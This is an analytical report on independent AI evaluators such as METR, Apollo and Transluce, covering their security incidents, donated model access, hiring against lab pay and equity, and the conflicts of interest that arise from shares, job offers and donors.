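Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. In 2012 the main federal regulator of JPMorgan Chase had about 65 examiners on site at a bank with around 260,000 employees, or one for every 4,000. METR's team of six at Anthropic has a higher ratio, about one for every 880 employees. The bank examiners nonetheless failed to stop trades that lost the bank about $6 billion that year, even though they had legal powers and worked from standard reports that every large bank has to produce. METR has neither, and its team spends a good deal of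 time working out what to measure as it goes.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way for small teams of evaluators to do more. The lab states a specific safety claim and the evaluators try to verify or refute it, so they don't have to search the whole company for problems. The lab does much of the work because it has to assemble the evidence. But it could choose claims that are easy to defend, so someone outside the lab still needs time to think about which claims are missing. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources.

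### Costs that do not shrink with size

An evaluator that holds a lab's secrets attracts some of the same attackers as the lab but has far fewer people to stop them. In August, METR (2026) described two incidents from the spring. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either, but some was accessible in principle during the second. It treated both as near-misses.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had added a dashboard, written largely by AI, that was meant to require a Google login. A fault in the code silently disabled the login, leaving the dashboard open to anyone for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its access key, which let the attacker use an AI developer's public models on METR's account. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

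METR's staff didn't notice because their own work also makes very heavy use of models and constantly produces odd error messages. Their internal dashboard didn't show everyone when the account was hitting its usage limits. The credits were free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The attacks in May were more deliberate. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get at unreleased models. The hackers used AI agents to scan METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords, and sent staff deceptive messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data until it knew how far the attack had gone. This presumably delayed any work on unreleased models.

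In the same period, METR had accidentally left open a route to unpublished evaluation data, including some from sensitive models. It took the affected service offline after the tip, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had tested that service in passing but apparently missed the flaw. A larger security team might have caught the problem before the service went back up, although large companies make such mistakes too.

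METR has since hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from its security consultants, Calif. It has separated its public systems from its internal ones and now reviews any application a researcher wants to put online. Two specialists at the salary METR advertises for an application security engineer would cost $660,000 to $1.16 million a year, or 8% to 14% of its total spending in 2024. The same salaries would be a negligible share of Anthropic's spending.

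METR keeps its most sensitive information, such as details of training methods and release dates, behind internal barriers. A researcher who knows one company's secrets can't necessarily help assess another, so as METR works with more labs, it may be less able to move its 25 technical staff between assessments. The other 7 of the 32 staff it lists in technical and operations jobs help run the organization.

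Testing is also getting more expensive. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that assessing a complete agent remains costly, according to EconoTimes. The software around a model affects what it can do, and a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. Evaluators therefore have to test combinations of models and software, and the number worth testing depends on what the labs build, regardless of the evaluator's size.

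### Model access that budgets leave out

Evaluators could not afford much of their testing at normal prices. Developers charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text, and METR uses free tokens from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. US charities generally leave donated services out of the revenue on their tax returns, so METR's reported revenue of $13.6 million probably excludes most or all of this support.

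The theft in March gives a rare indication of the scale of METR's free access. An outsider used $600,000 of credits in three weeks, a rate of over $10 million a year, and METR's staff at first thought the increase was part of an evaluation. METR's own use may have been lower than the thief's, and surely varies from month to month, but it must have been high enough for such an increase to seem plausible. At the thief's rate, free access would be worth more than METR's total spending in 2024.

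Epoch AI, a nonprofit, has to raise money to pay for computing. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave it $600,000 specifically for that purpose, the same amount that the intruder at METR used in three weeks.

Donated access costs a lab less than its list price, because the price includes a margin and the lab may have spare capacity at quiet times. It can also be worth more than the list price to the evaluator. METR could not buy access to an unreleased model or to a model's raw reasoning through an ordinary customer account at any price. For the pilot with Transluce, OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing devices and desks, but is not paying Transluce or its staff.

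Free tokens also substitute for staff, because METR uses them for its own engineering as well as for tests. METR found that AI agents can complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if the result is easy to check. A team of 40 with plenty of agents can build more than a team that size could in 2023. The labs have the same agents, usually in stronger, unreleased versions, and much more computing power to run them on, so agents probably help the labs more than they help METR. If the companies stopped donating tokens, METR would have to run fewer tests or buy tokens with money it has raised to hire people.

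## Does the pay gap explain why evaluators struggle to hire and keep people?

The pay gap explains part of the problem. Lab shares make it expensive for experienced staff to leave, and a nonprofit has nothing equivalent to offer. But the UK AI Security Institute pays far less than METR and has at least four times as many technical staff, so low pay alone doesn't stop an evaluator from hiring. Also, many researchers who worry about AI choose labs because they think they can do more good there. Much of the public evidence comes from a few people who wrote about why they made a career move.

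### The shortage at METR

In August 2026, Business Insider published an article about METR with a headline about $500,000 salaries not being enough to fix a talent shortage. In it, Barnes says that METR would ideally be several times larger and can't keep up with the work, according to 金融界. Governments, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, says the shortage already limits which questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally. Parikh would like the whole field to be ten times its current size.

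Barnes's claim that people are scarcer than money is about METR's budget, not about whether candidates care about pay. An employer with plenty of money can still lose candidates to a competitor that offers something it can't. METR's president, Chris Painter, acknowledges in the same article that METR roughly matches companies' salaries but offers no stock. In the third quarter of 2026, equity cost Anthropic an average of about $882,000 per employee at an annual rate. For a candidate with an offer like that, $503,000 in cash is not an especially high salary.

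Employers who can't find enough people usually have to pay more, and that would probably work for METR alone. It needs about 40 more people to double in size, and the labs employ thousands. Raising pay would work less well if every evaluator did it at once, because for the next few years they would mostly be competing for the same people. Low pay could therefore explain why METR struggles to hire, even if the field as a whole has too few people with the right skills.

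### Telling the explanations apart

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| No equity | Candidates with lab offers turn evaluators down, and more lab staff apply once they have sold their shares |
| Too few people with the skills | Jobs stay open even at assurance firms that offer equity |
| Better access and computing at labs | Evaluators fill jobs embedded in a lab more easily than their other jobs |
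| Location and visas | Candidates decline because of where the job is, and a new office brings in new applicants |
| High standards | Evaluators make few offers, and candidates accept most of them |

The most useful number would be the share of an evaluator's job offers that candidates accept. A low share would suggest that equity, access or location is the obstacle, while a high share would suggest that the evaluator can't find enough people it wants to hire. Apollo Research reported in 2024 that every first-choice candidate had accepted, when it was a nonprofit and could not offer equity. That counts against equity as the main obstacle, but it covers only a few hires, made before most of the rise in Anthropic's value. Apollo has since added equity and promised further raises, so candidates may have become harder to recruit.

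The UK institute is a stronger counterexample because it is much larger. A researcher in the middle of its level 6 earns about 77% less than the illustrative lab offer of $750,000 a year used earlier. If pay were decisive, the institute should have the smallest technical team, but it has the largest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the institute hires at junior levels and many of its recruits probably had no such offer. It also had generous public funding early on. Still, over 100 technical people have accepted pay far below what METR would be willing to advertise.

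Anthropic's listing should provide a better test, because its staff can sell much more of their stock from early 2027. If people stay at Anthropic because of their unsold shares, evaluators should get more applications from them during 2027. Applications should change little if the problem is a shortage of skills. The test will be imperfect, because many employees will still have unvested shares and some who cash out will stop working.

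Google DeepMind staff can sell Alphabet shares as they vest, so fewer of them should be waiting for a chance to sell than at Anthropic. If equity matters most, METR should find it easier to recruit from Google DeepMind than it has from Anthropic before its listing.

### Researchers who left labs

Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In September 2026, both said they were joining METR to investigate incidents in which AI systems stray from human instructions or intentions, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Both called for companies to be more open about such incidents. Engels had studied how later stages of training shape a model and stress-tested its alignment, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, his profile at MATS, a training program for safety researchers.

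In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that even holding AI progress at its current pace would be better than the acceleration the companies want. That would take political will, which Benton doesn't expect to appear while the public can't see what is happening inside the companies. A lab could lose control of its systems without anyone outside finding out. Benton hopes METR can change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible.

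Benton left Anthropic at the end of August, less than three months before the company listed, and doesn't mention pay or shares. Whatever Benton gave up wasn't enough to prevent the move. Equity may still matter to others in the same position, but Benton's account of former colleagues suggests a different reason for staying. Benton says many of them are terrified of the systems they are building but feel trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. Someone who believes that won't leave for METR even if it matches their pay and equity.

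Jacob Coxon's resignation is a better test of whether equity keeps people at a lab. He left Anthropic in September over concerns about safety, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Financially, that was close to the worst time to resign, since two more months might have earned him more than $1 million if his grant was typical of what Anthropic was promising by then. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His case shows that unvested equity doesn't keep everyone at a lab, but it doesn't show that evaluators can recruit those who leave.

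Others have left labs to start new organizations. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI but does not perform them. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including rent and other overhead, so average salaries must be well below METR's maximum. Some of the money came from current and former lab employees. Lab employees who have become rich on shares can therefore fund outside scrutiny without leaving their jobs, which helps evaluators' budgets but not their hiring.

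Ryan Greenblatt's move to METR is a different case because he came from Redwood Research, another charity. Redwood has no shares, so he gave up no equity, and judging by METR's salary ranges, he may well have received a raise. The move also did not increase the number of people in the field, since Redwood also reviews labs' safety measures, including OpenAI's monitoring system this autumn. One would expect more moves like this if all the evaluators raised pay at the same time.

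### Moves towards labs

Moves from evaluators to labs get much less attention. Researchers who quit a lab in protest have a reason to explain their decision publicly, which those who leave an evaluator for a lab usually lack. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. METR's *Josh Clymer* lists one former member of technical staff, who worked on how AI could cause catastrophic harm, but doesn't say where he went next. A list of famous moves will therefore make evaluators look better at attracting people than they are.

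The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did explain his move to a lab, though he came from a charitable funder, not an evaluator. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, where he led research into how much was at stake in advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says his new job is to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written principles behind it. No evaluator could offer that job at any salary, because evaluators can test or criticize Claude's character but only Anthropic can decide what it should be.

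Barnes has given better evidence of which way people move overall, although it comes from memory. In an online discussion soon after METR hired Ajeya Cotra, another former Coefficient Giving researcher, Barnes named 30 people who had worked at Anthropic and already had years of experience in technical safety research. She listed 21 as coming from OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine from universities or nonprofits, and expected to be wrong about roughly two. The group of nine alone is more than a third the size of METR's current technical staff.

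Judging by the larger group of 21, safety researchers who become unhappy at one lab often move to another. Jan Leike did so in 2024, when he left OpenAI for Anthropic and accused his former employer of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Fortune (2025) recalled. A researcher in that position doesn't have to choose between principles and equity if a rival lab seems to offer both. Because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, evaluators have therefore probably missed out on recruits who would never have considered staying at OpenAI. If that reputation weakens, as Benton's and Coxon's departures suggest it might, evaluators could gain more from that than from raising pay.

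People have left government institutes for reasons unrelated to lab pay. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the British institute, where he became chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he joined because he thought coordination between AI developers and the rest of society was important and neglected. His later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, calls the institute his favorite job so far but announces that he is leaving, for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that he will start a nonprofit that studies alignment rather than join a lab. The essay also encourages other experienced researchers to apply for his job.

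Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was in line to direct the US government's CAISI until the Commerce Department changed its mind during his onboarding, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that account is right, he had accepted a government salary and politics or bureaucracy blocked his appointment, so a higher federal pay cap would not have helped.

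### What a few moves can show

The departures from labs show that some capable people will give up lab pay for outside work. They are little evidence of how many would, because people who decide to stay rarely announce it. The first to leave are also likely to be those who care most about independent oversight or least about money, so an evaluator would probably have to offer later recruits something more.

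A few moves can still matter a great deal to an evaluator. Benton and Engels are two of thousands of lab researchers, but they equal 8% of METR's 25 technical staff. If METR hired one lab researcher a month for two years, it would roughly double its technical team, and the labs would lose only a small share of their researchers. Hiring at that rate depends on whether a dozen suitable people a year will accept METR's offers, which can't be determined from average lab pay.

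### Turnover

The data firm Zeki tracks how many researchers and advanced engineers join AI companies for each one who leaves. Fortune (2026) reported in August that in the spring of 2023 Google DeepMind was hiring about 12 for each one it lost, but only about two by the summer of 2026. The ratio for 2025 was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

Anthropic's figure looks like extraordinary loyalty, but most of it comes from rapid growth. A company that hires 22 people for each one who leaves gains 21, so dividing its growth by 21 gives the number of departures. On the headcounts given earlier, and at a steady percentage rate of growth, Anthropic would have added almost 1,600 people in 2025 and lost about 75, or roughly 5% of its average headcount that year. (This assumes that Zeki's ratio applies to all staff, when it covers only technical ones.)

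A company that hires two people for every one who leaves grows by as many people as it loses. If Google DeepMind's technical staff grew by 5% in a year at that ratio, about 5% of them left. On these assumptions, the departure rate is the same as at Anthropic, even though the two companies' ratios differ elevenfold. Google DeepMind may well have the higher rate, but we can't tell from the ratios alone.

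Where people go is more informative. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the 12 months before Fortune's report, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At most 40% went anywhere else, including startups, universities, other technology companies and evaluators. Contracts may affect this pattern, because Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months after they leave. METR, a charity that builds no models, may not count as a rival, so it could in principle hire these researchers sooner than Anthropic could.

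Turnover figures for a small evaluator would be hard to interpret even if they were complete. If each of METR's 40 employees had a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, four would leave on average, but any number from one to eight would be unsurprising. Measured turnover could therefore be anything from 2.5% to 20% with no change in how attractive the job is, so one year's figure would not prove whether METR has a retention problem.

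Vacancies are ambiguous evidence too. The British institute was hiring at every level from junior to principal scientist in September, which could mean that it was growing, that people had left, or that it couldn't fill the posts. CAISI's teams had no openings at the end of that month, but that doesn't show that CAISI was doing well.

### How scarce are the skills?

Kevin Frazier, who teaches at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that few people can answer the technical and internal governance questions an auditor must ask. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, said continuous auditing was very demanding but did not think the staffing problem was insurmountable.

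A Massachusetts bill gives a rough idea of how many people strict oversight would need. It would require a yearly compliance audit of each company and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If the law covered five developers, evaluators would have to do 15 risk evaluations a year. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months and covers one category of risk, so 15 projects of that size would need 30 people working full-time for the year. Covering four categories would take 120 people, not counting the compliance audits.

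That is three times METR's entire staff, so Frazier and Irwin are right that existing evaluators couldn't do it. But 120 people is a small number compared with how many labs hire. If only 3% of the employees Anthropic added between the end of 2024 and September 2026 could do METR's kind of work, Anthropic alone added about 130 such people. The necessary skills are rare, but the bigger problem for evaluators is that most of the people who have them already work at labs.

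People with experience in evaluation may be scarcer than people who could learn it. METR now asks applicants for general technical jobs to have led large projects, but it has hired people with much less experience, so some of its shortage is a matter of choice. A team of 25 can supervise only a limited number of beginners, and METR may reasonably prefer to wait for someone who can run a project alone. But organizations that hire only experienced people depend on others to train them, and in this field the labs do most of that training.

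### Does METR take people from other safety work?

METR has also limited its own pool of candidates. In the same online discussion where she listed Anthropic's staff, Barnes said she didn't want to pull people away from other useful work and kept this in mind when hiring. She estimated that only two or three METR employees had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before joining.

A critic disagreed. The critic recognized about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and named 14, including Barnes. The critic argued that most of them would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist.

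Barnes replied that she had meant full-time technical jobs, not any involvement in the field, and went through the names. METR had hired one straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate. Several more had worked in grantmaking or other roles that she didn't consider technical. She also added a name the critic had missed. By her count, two people clearly fit her description and up to four more were borderline, so her first estimate was somewhat low. She conceded that she had overstated the claim but still thought METR had done little harm to the supply of technical safety researchers.

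The disagreement was partly about which people are scarce. A second critic thought that generalists, founders and good communicators were worth more to the field than technical researchers, and that METR and Apollo had hired more of them than anyone except the labs. Barnes answered that the British institute was much larger than either and that Coefficient Giving employed more generalists than METR. Another participant agreed with her about technical staff and thought Anthropic had taken far more people from the field. The same participant thought Google DeepMind had done less damage, partly because many of its researchers would rather live in London.

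Barnes was probably right about technical researchers, since a staff of 40 can't have taken in many. But the critics' broader point still holds, because someone with years of experience around AI safety usually has other useful things to do, whatever their last job title was. The exchange also weakens the case that equity explains METR's difficulties. If METR avoids recruiting from other safety groups, it has to rely mainly on newcomers and on lab staff, for whom equity matters most.

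Barnes also said that more than one person on the list had been unusually available for personal reasons, as someone might be if their health or location ruled out other jobs. METR did well to find them, but it can't count on finding 40 more.

### Access, computing and location

Access to models seems to have long kept safety researchers inside labs. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research, because most of what he wanted to do needed a lab's models and scale. He now calls that "a bad take". Some work is easiest to do inside a company, such as large training experiments or studies that need full access to the newest models' internals. But he thinks lab researchers come to see that work as the only kind that matters, and he blames this partly on groupthink. Irving was about to start an independent research group when he wrote this, so he had an interest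 in the conclusion, but he had also worked both inside and outside labs for years.

If lack of access to unreleased models is a major obstacle to hiring at METR, its embedded team at Anthropic should help, because researchers no longer have to join the company that makes those models to study them. METR still can't offer the computing power to train a frontier model, so the embedded team should appeal more to people who want to examine models than to people who want to build safer ones.

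Location affects individual decisions but probably explains less of METR's shortage. Its office is across the bay from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it competes for people who already live nearby, and it helps pay for others to relocate. METR is also probably exempt from the visa lottery, which should make it easier for METR than for a lab to hire foreign researchers. But someone who wants to stay in London can choose between Google DeepMind, Apollo and the British institute, and METR would have to persuade them to move to California.

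### The price of a mission

A compensating differential is the pay people give up for a more attractive job. The economist Scott Stern studied biologists who had several job offers at once and found that employers who let scientists publish their work offered salaries roughly a quarter lower. He compared offers made to the same person because lower pay might otherwise just mean that a less able scientist took the job. But the study measured the value of publishing rather than a social mission, and biologists earn much less than AI researchers.

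If AI researchers valued METR's work about as much as those biologists valued publishing, many of them would decline its offers. In the section on nonprofit pay, the evaluator's $500,000 a year came to a third less than the lab's package over four years if the lab's share price stayed flat, and two thirds less if it tripled. A researcher willing to give up a quarter of the lab's pay but not a third would go to the lab. Raising the evaluator's salary to about $563,000 would reduce the gap to a quarter if the share price stayed flat, and METR already advertises more than that for its most senior security jobs.

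METR's mission gives it less of an advantage in hiring because labs recruit on mission too. Anthropic's culture interview, which all candidates go through, includes a question about money and mission, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). A candidate who believes in Anthropic's mission sees no reason to take a pay cut to work at METR, so METR has to find people who care about safety but doubt that a lab is the best place to work on it.

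A rise in lab share prices makes it harder for METR to recruit from labs, but it doesn't give METR's own staff much more reason to leave unless the labs also make their new grants larger. A lab employee whose shares have tripled has a lot to lose by leaving. A METR employee who turned down the same shares may regret it, but a lab that makes a new offer will normally calculate the number of shares at the current price. Someone who could have had $400,000 of shares a year in 2025 might be offered the same value in 2026, in fewer shares.

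## Who ends up auditing, and how do lab shares and job offers affect their independence?

The people who lose least by taking an evaluation job are former lab staff who have already earned their shares, early-career researchers without a lab offer, and people who care enough about the work to accept less money. Many of them have some reason to stay on good terms with a lab. They may own its shares or hope to work there, and the donors who fund their salaries may have invested in it. Evaluators have fairly strict rules about shares, weaker rules about job prospects, and hardly any rules about what their donors own.

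### Whom the pay gap selects

Vested shares stay with an employee who leaves, so a lab researcher who already has $10 million of them can afford to live on a METR salary. A rising share price makes it more expensive to leave before shares vest but easier to leave afterwards, and Anthropic's listing could make leaving easier for hundreds of people with vested shares during 2027. They know how a lab trains and monitors its models, which is knowledge evaluators need, but much of their wealth may be in that lab's shares.

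Evaluators offer early-career researchers a chance to work with unreleased models, which few other employers can do. After a few years, these researchers have publications and lab contacts, and a lab can pay them far more. Evaluators are therefore likely to lose people just as they become most useful, and those who stay may want to keep the option of leaving for a lab.

Evaluators who take a large pay cut for the mission have less reason to please a lab. But most of them probably already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic when they applied, and many found the field through the same few charities and training programs, so they may agree too readily about how dangerous a model is. The pay gap could therefore bias evaluators towards alarm as well as leniency.

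METR's staff list allows a partial check on this. It names at least 27 technical staff but gives only their job titles, so their work histories have to come from individual biographies, press reports and professional profiles. These sources give histories for six of them.

| Background before METR | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 3 | Joe Benton (Anthropic), Tom Cunningham (OpenAI), Josh Engels (Google DeepMind) |
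| Charity, funder or university institute | 3 | Ajeya Cotra (Coefficient Giving), Ryan Greenblatt (Redwood Research), Megan Kinniment (several) |
| Not established | 21 | |

Former lab staff make up at least 11% of the 27, and would make up 89% if everyone in the last row also came from a lab. The true share is probably much closer to 11%, because press coverage makes moves from labs easier to find than other moves. Barnes's estimate that only two or three METR employees had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety also suggests a low share, though it leaves out people like Cunningham, who was a data scientist at OpenAI.

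Lab experience doesn't seem necessary for a senior role. Kinniment leads METR's work on creating benchmarks, and METR's *Megan Kinniment* lists two research institutes and a campaign group among her previous employers, but no lab. But Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, has worked for two labs. At OpenAI she helped develop safety targets and tested models before release, and at DeepMind she worked with the chief scientist, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*.

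The early-career group is harder to count. Barnes has mentioned two hires who came directly from university, and METR recruited from PhD programs in the spring of 2026. Public profiles can also be wrong. The Org's profile of Tom Cunningham shows him joining METR in October 2025 and leaving OpenAI in November, which is more likely an error than a month of working for both.

Transluce, the other nonprofit inside OpenAI this winter, has more academic origins. Its founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, both came from university research. Their backgrounds show that an evaluator doesn't have to be started by people from an AI lab, but they are little evidence of where the rest of its staff came from.

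### Shares from a past job

Someone who owns 100,000 Anthropic shares loses $83,000 if a critical report lowers the share price by 1% from the listing price of $83. That is 17% to 29% of a year's pay on METR's general salary range. A stake like this can bias even an honest evaluator, because risk assessments involve many judgement calls about ambiguous evidence and it is easy to make several of them in the lab's favour.

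Shares in a rival lab are a less obvious problem. An Anthropic shareholder who assesses OpenAI might gain from a harsh report if customers switched to Anthropic, but might lose if it frightened investors away from AI companies in general. Readers can't tell which way the bias would go, but they would still want to know about the shares.

Barnes has pledged to donate 80% of any equity she has in OpenAI. Suppose a former employee with the same pledge held $5 million of shares. A 1% fall in the share price would cost the holder $10,000 and reduce future donations by $40,000. The pledge removes most of the holder's personal financial interest, but the holder may also care about the donations, and the remaining 20% could still be a lot of money. Selling the shares and giving away the cash would end the financial tie.

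Even after a listing, the lock-up can prevent former employees from selling their shares. A researcher who left Anthropic for an evaluator in the autumn of 2026 may have been unable to sell most of any vested shares until 2027. Until then, the evaluator can assign that person to audit a different company.

Most evaluators' rules on shares rely on recusal. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the firm to excluding anyone with a financial interest in an organization from evaluating it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires the same for "significant" interests, including those of a spouse or dependent, but Transluce doesn't define the term. Anthropic also believes its evaluators shouldn't own its equity.

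The law is stricter for staff of the US government's center. It is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. Listed shares worth up to $15,000 are generally exempt. At the listing price, $15,000 would buy about 180 Anthropic shares.

### Hopes of a lab job

The prospect of a job at a lab can influence an evaluator as much as owning a block of its shares. In the earlier four-year comparison, the lab paid $1 million more than the evaluator if the lab's share price stayed flat. A researcher who thinks a harsh report would cut the chance of a later offer from 30% to 20% would therefore lose $100,000 in expected pay by publishing it.

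These probabilities are invented, and the effect could go the other way. A lab's security team might be keen to hire the evaluator who broke its monitoring software. An ambitious evaluator therefore has good reason to find impressive technical flaws, but less reason to embarrass the lab's leaders, for example by concluding that they broke a promise.

METR disclosed a conflict of interest in its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had discussed a job with one member of the team and made an offer, which the person turned down. A colleague with no such conflict checked that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an AI news site's summary of METR's report. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher tracing the AI industry's ties to academia, is more critical. In *Manufacturing Independence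 in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he describes the case as someone seeking a job at a company while evaluating it, and he doesn't mention that the person declined the offer or that a colleague checked the work.

Both omissions matter. The person turned down a job at Anthropic weeks before the company's stock market listing, when a typical package there was probably worth at least twice a METR salary. That is some evidence that money wasn't decisive. But the offer was also a reminder that such jobs are available, and someone who declines one can ask again a few months later.

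The conflict could have affected a large part of the assessment. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the project for eleven weeks, so one full-time member would have done about 40% of the work. A reviewer can check that person's calculations and whether the conclusions follow, but can't as easily check which questions the person chose not to ask in interviews. The team relied on about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff.

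The findings also depended heavily on judgement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration was similarly uncertain. Readers couldn't easily correct for any bias in these judgements, because which answer Anthropic would have preferred is unclear. A high figure might impress investors before a listing, while a low one would weaken the case for regulation.

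The usual safeguard is to take people off a project as soon as they start discussing a job with the organization being evaluated. US law requires this of federal employees because it treats the financial interests of an organization they are negotiating a job with as their own. METR could adopt the same rule without much difficulty. The rule would occasionally remove someone mid-project, which would set back a team of two or three, and staff might delay telling managers about job talks.

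A waiting period before evaluators can join a lab they assessed would be stronger. US law bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave the regulator. METR probably couldn't impose this by contract because it is based in California, which voids most agreements that keep people from taking a job elsewhere. A lab could promise not to hire the people who evaluate it for a year, but employers who agree not to hire each other's staff risk breaking competition law. The rule would probably require legislation, and it would make evaluation jobs less attractive to junior staff who hope to join a lab later.

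### Donors who own lab shares

An evaluator that owns no lab shares can still benefit indirectly from a lab's success if its donors own shares. When the shares rise in value, a foundation that holds them can give more to its grantees.

The commentator Kevin Bass makes the most extreme version of this argument. In a post on X, Bass (2026) claims that METR depends financially on Anthropic stock that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put into the Good Ventures Foundation. Bass values the stake at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

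That conclusion is wrong, since METR takes no money from AI companies and doesn't name Good Ventures among its donors. There is an older link through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which distributes much of Moskovitz's money. In 2022 it recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the nonprofit where METR began. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

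METR's list of donors supports a milder version of Bass's claim. It includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt and Moskovitz also invested. These investments don't show how much of Anthropic each of them still owns, or that any of them has tried to influence METR.

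Publishing one critical report would directly cost a grantee very little. Suppose a foundation holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, gives away 5% of its assets each year, and gives 1% of its grants to a particular evaluator. If a report lowers Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation loses $77 million and its yearly grants fall by $3.85 million. The evaluator loses $38,500 a year, which is negligible for METR, and none of it comes from the researcher's own money.

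The larger risk is that a donor becomes annoyed and stops giving. The field also depends more on a lab's success as a donor's stake in it grows. At a payout of 5% a year, a $500 million stake supports $25 million of grants and a $7.7 billion stake supports $385 million. An evaluator can protect itself by having many donors, as METR does, though several of METR's donors may have invested in the same lab.

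METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts "made by or at the direction of" people who work for frontier AI companies, so employees can't give through a charitable fund either. Transluce, but not METR, accepts gifts from lab employees, and it publishes the totals. In 2025 Anthropic employees provided 32% of Transluce's revenue and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted donations.

These donors do not control what Transluce publishes, but losing them would cost it more than a third of its revenue. Transluce is now examining OpenAI's products, which is awkward because employees of OpenAI's main rival gave Transluce almost a third of its income. Transluce promises to disclose such funding alongside its results, and readers of the OpenAI assessment will need that disclosure.

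METR's ban on donations from lab employees also has a gap. As worded, it doesn't cover investors, and someone could resign from Anthropic with $20 million of shares and donate some of the money the next day. Transluce's published percentages have the same limitation, because they count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. This didn't matter much when few people had left labs with fortunes. After Anthropic's listing, former employees could become some of the largest donors to AI safety, and extending the ban to them for a few years after they leave would cost METR much more in lost donations than the current ban does.

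### METR's conflict policy and the AEF-1 standard

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any remaining ones in the relevant report. To decide whether a conflict is serious, its staff are supposed to write down the full details and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

This is a sensible test because it covers ties that nobody thought to list in advance. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to judge how a tie would look to an outsider. People in the field often have friends at the labs or once worked there, so staff may see a tie as normal when an outsider would find it troubling. METR could ask a few people outside the field for their view.

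The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR and Transluce, has a common standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for calling a third-party evaluation independent. The developer must not control the evaluator's organization or finances. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Evaluators also complete a checklist, which includes questions about whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor, and about ownership, including any equity a competitor holds in the evaluator.

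METR's staff contributed to the AEF-1 standard, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so people who must meet the standard helped decide how strict it would be. Industries often write their first standards themselves, and METR's experience was presumably useful.

Bak-Coleman's most convincing criticism is of the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or has an offer from it can truthfully answer no. In the job-talks case, METR answered no on the checklist and disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report.

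His other examples are Cunningham and Luke Hewitt. Cunningham left OpenAI in late 2025 and worked on METR's study of four companies, including OpenAI, in early 2026. METR didn't mention his previous job in its AEF-1 checklist. Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on how persuasive its models might be, contributed to its published document on GPT-4o's safety, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Both histories are public, but readers would have to look up every contributor to find them.

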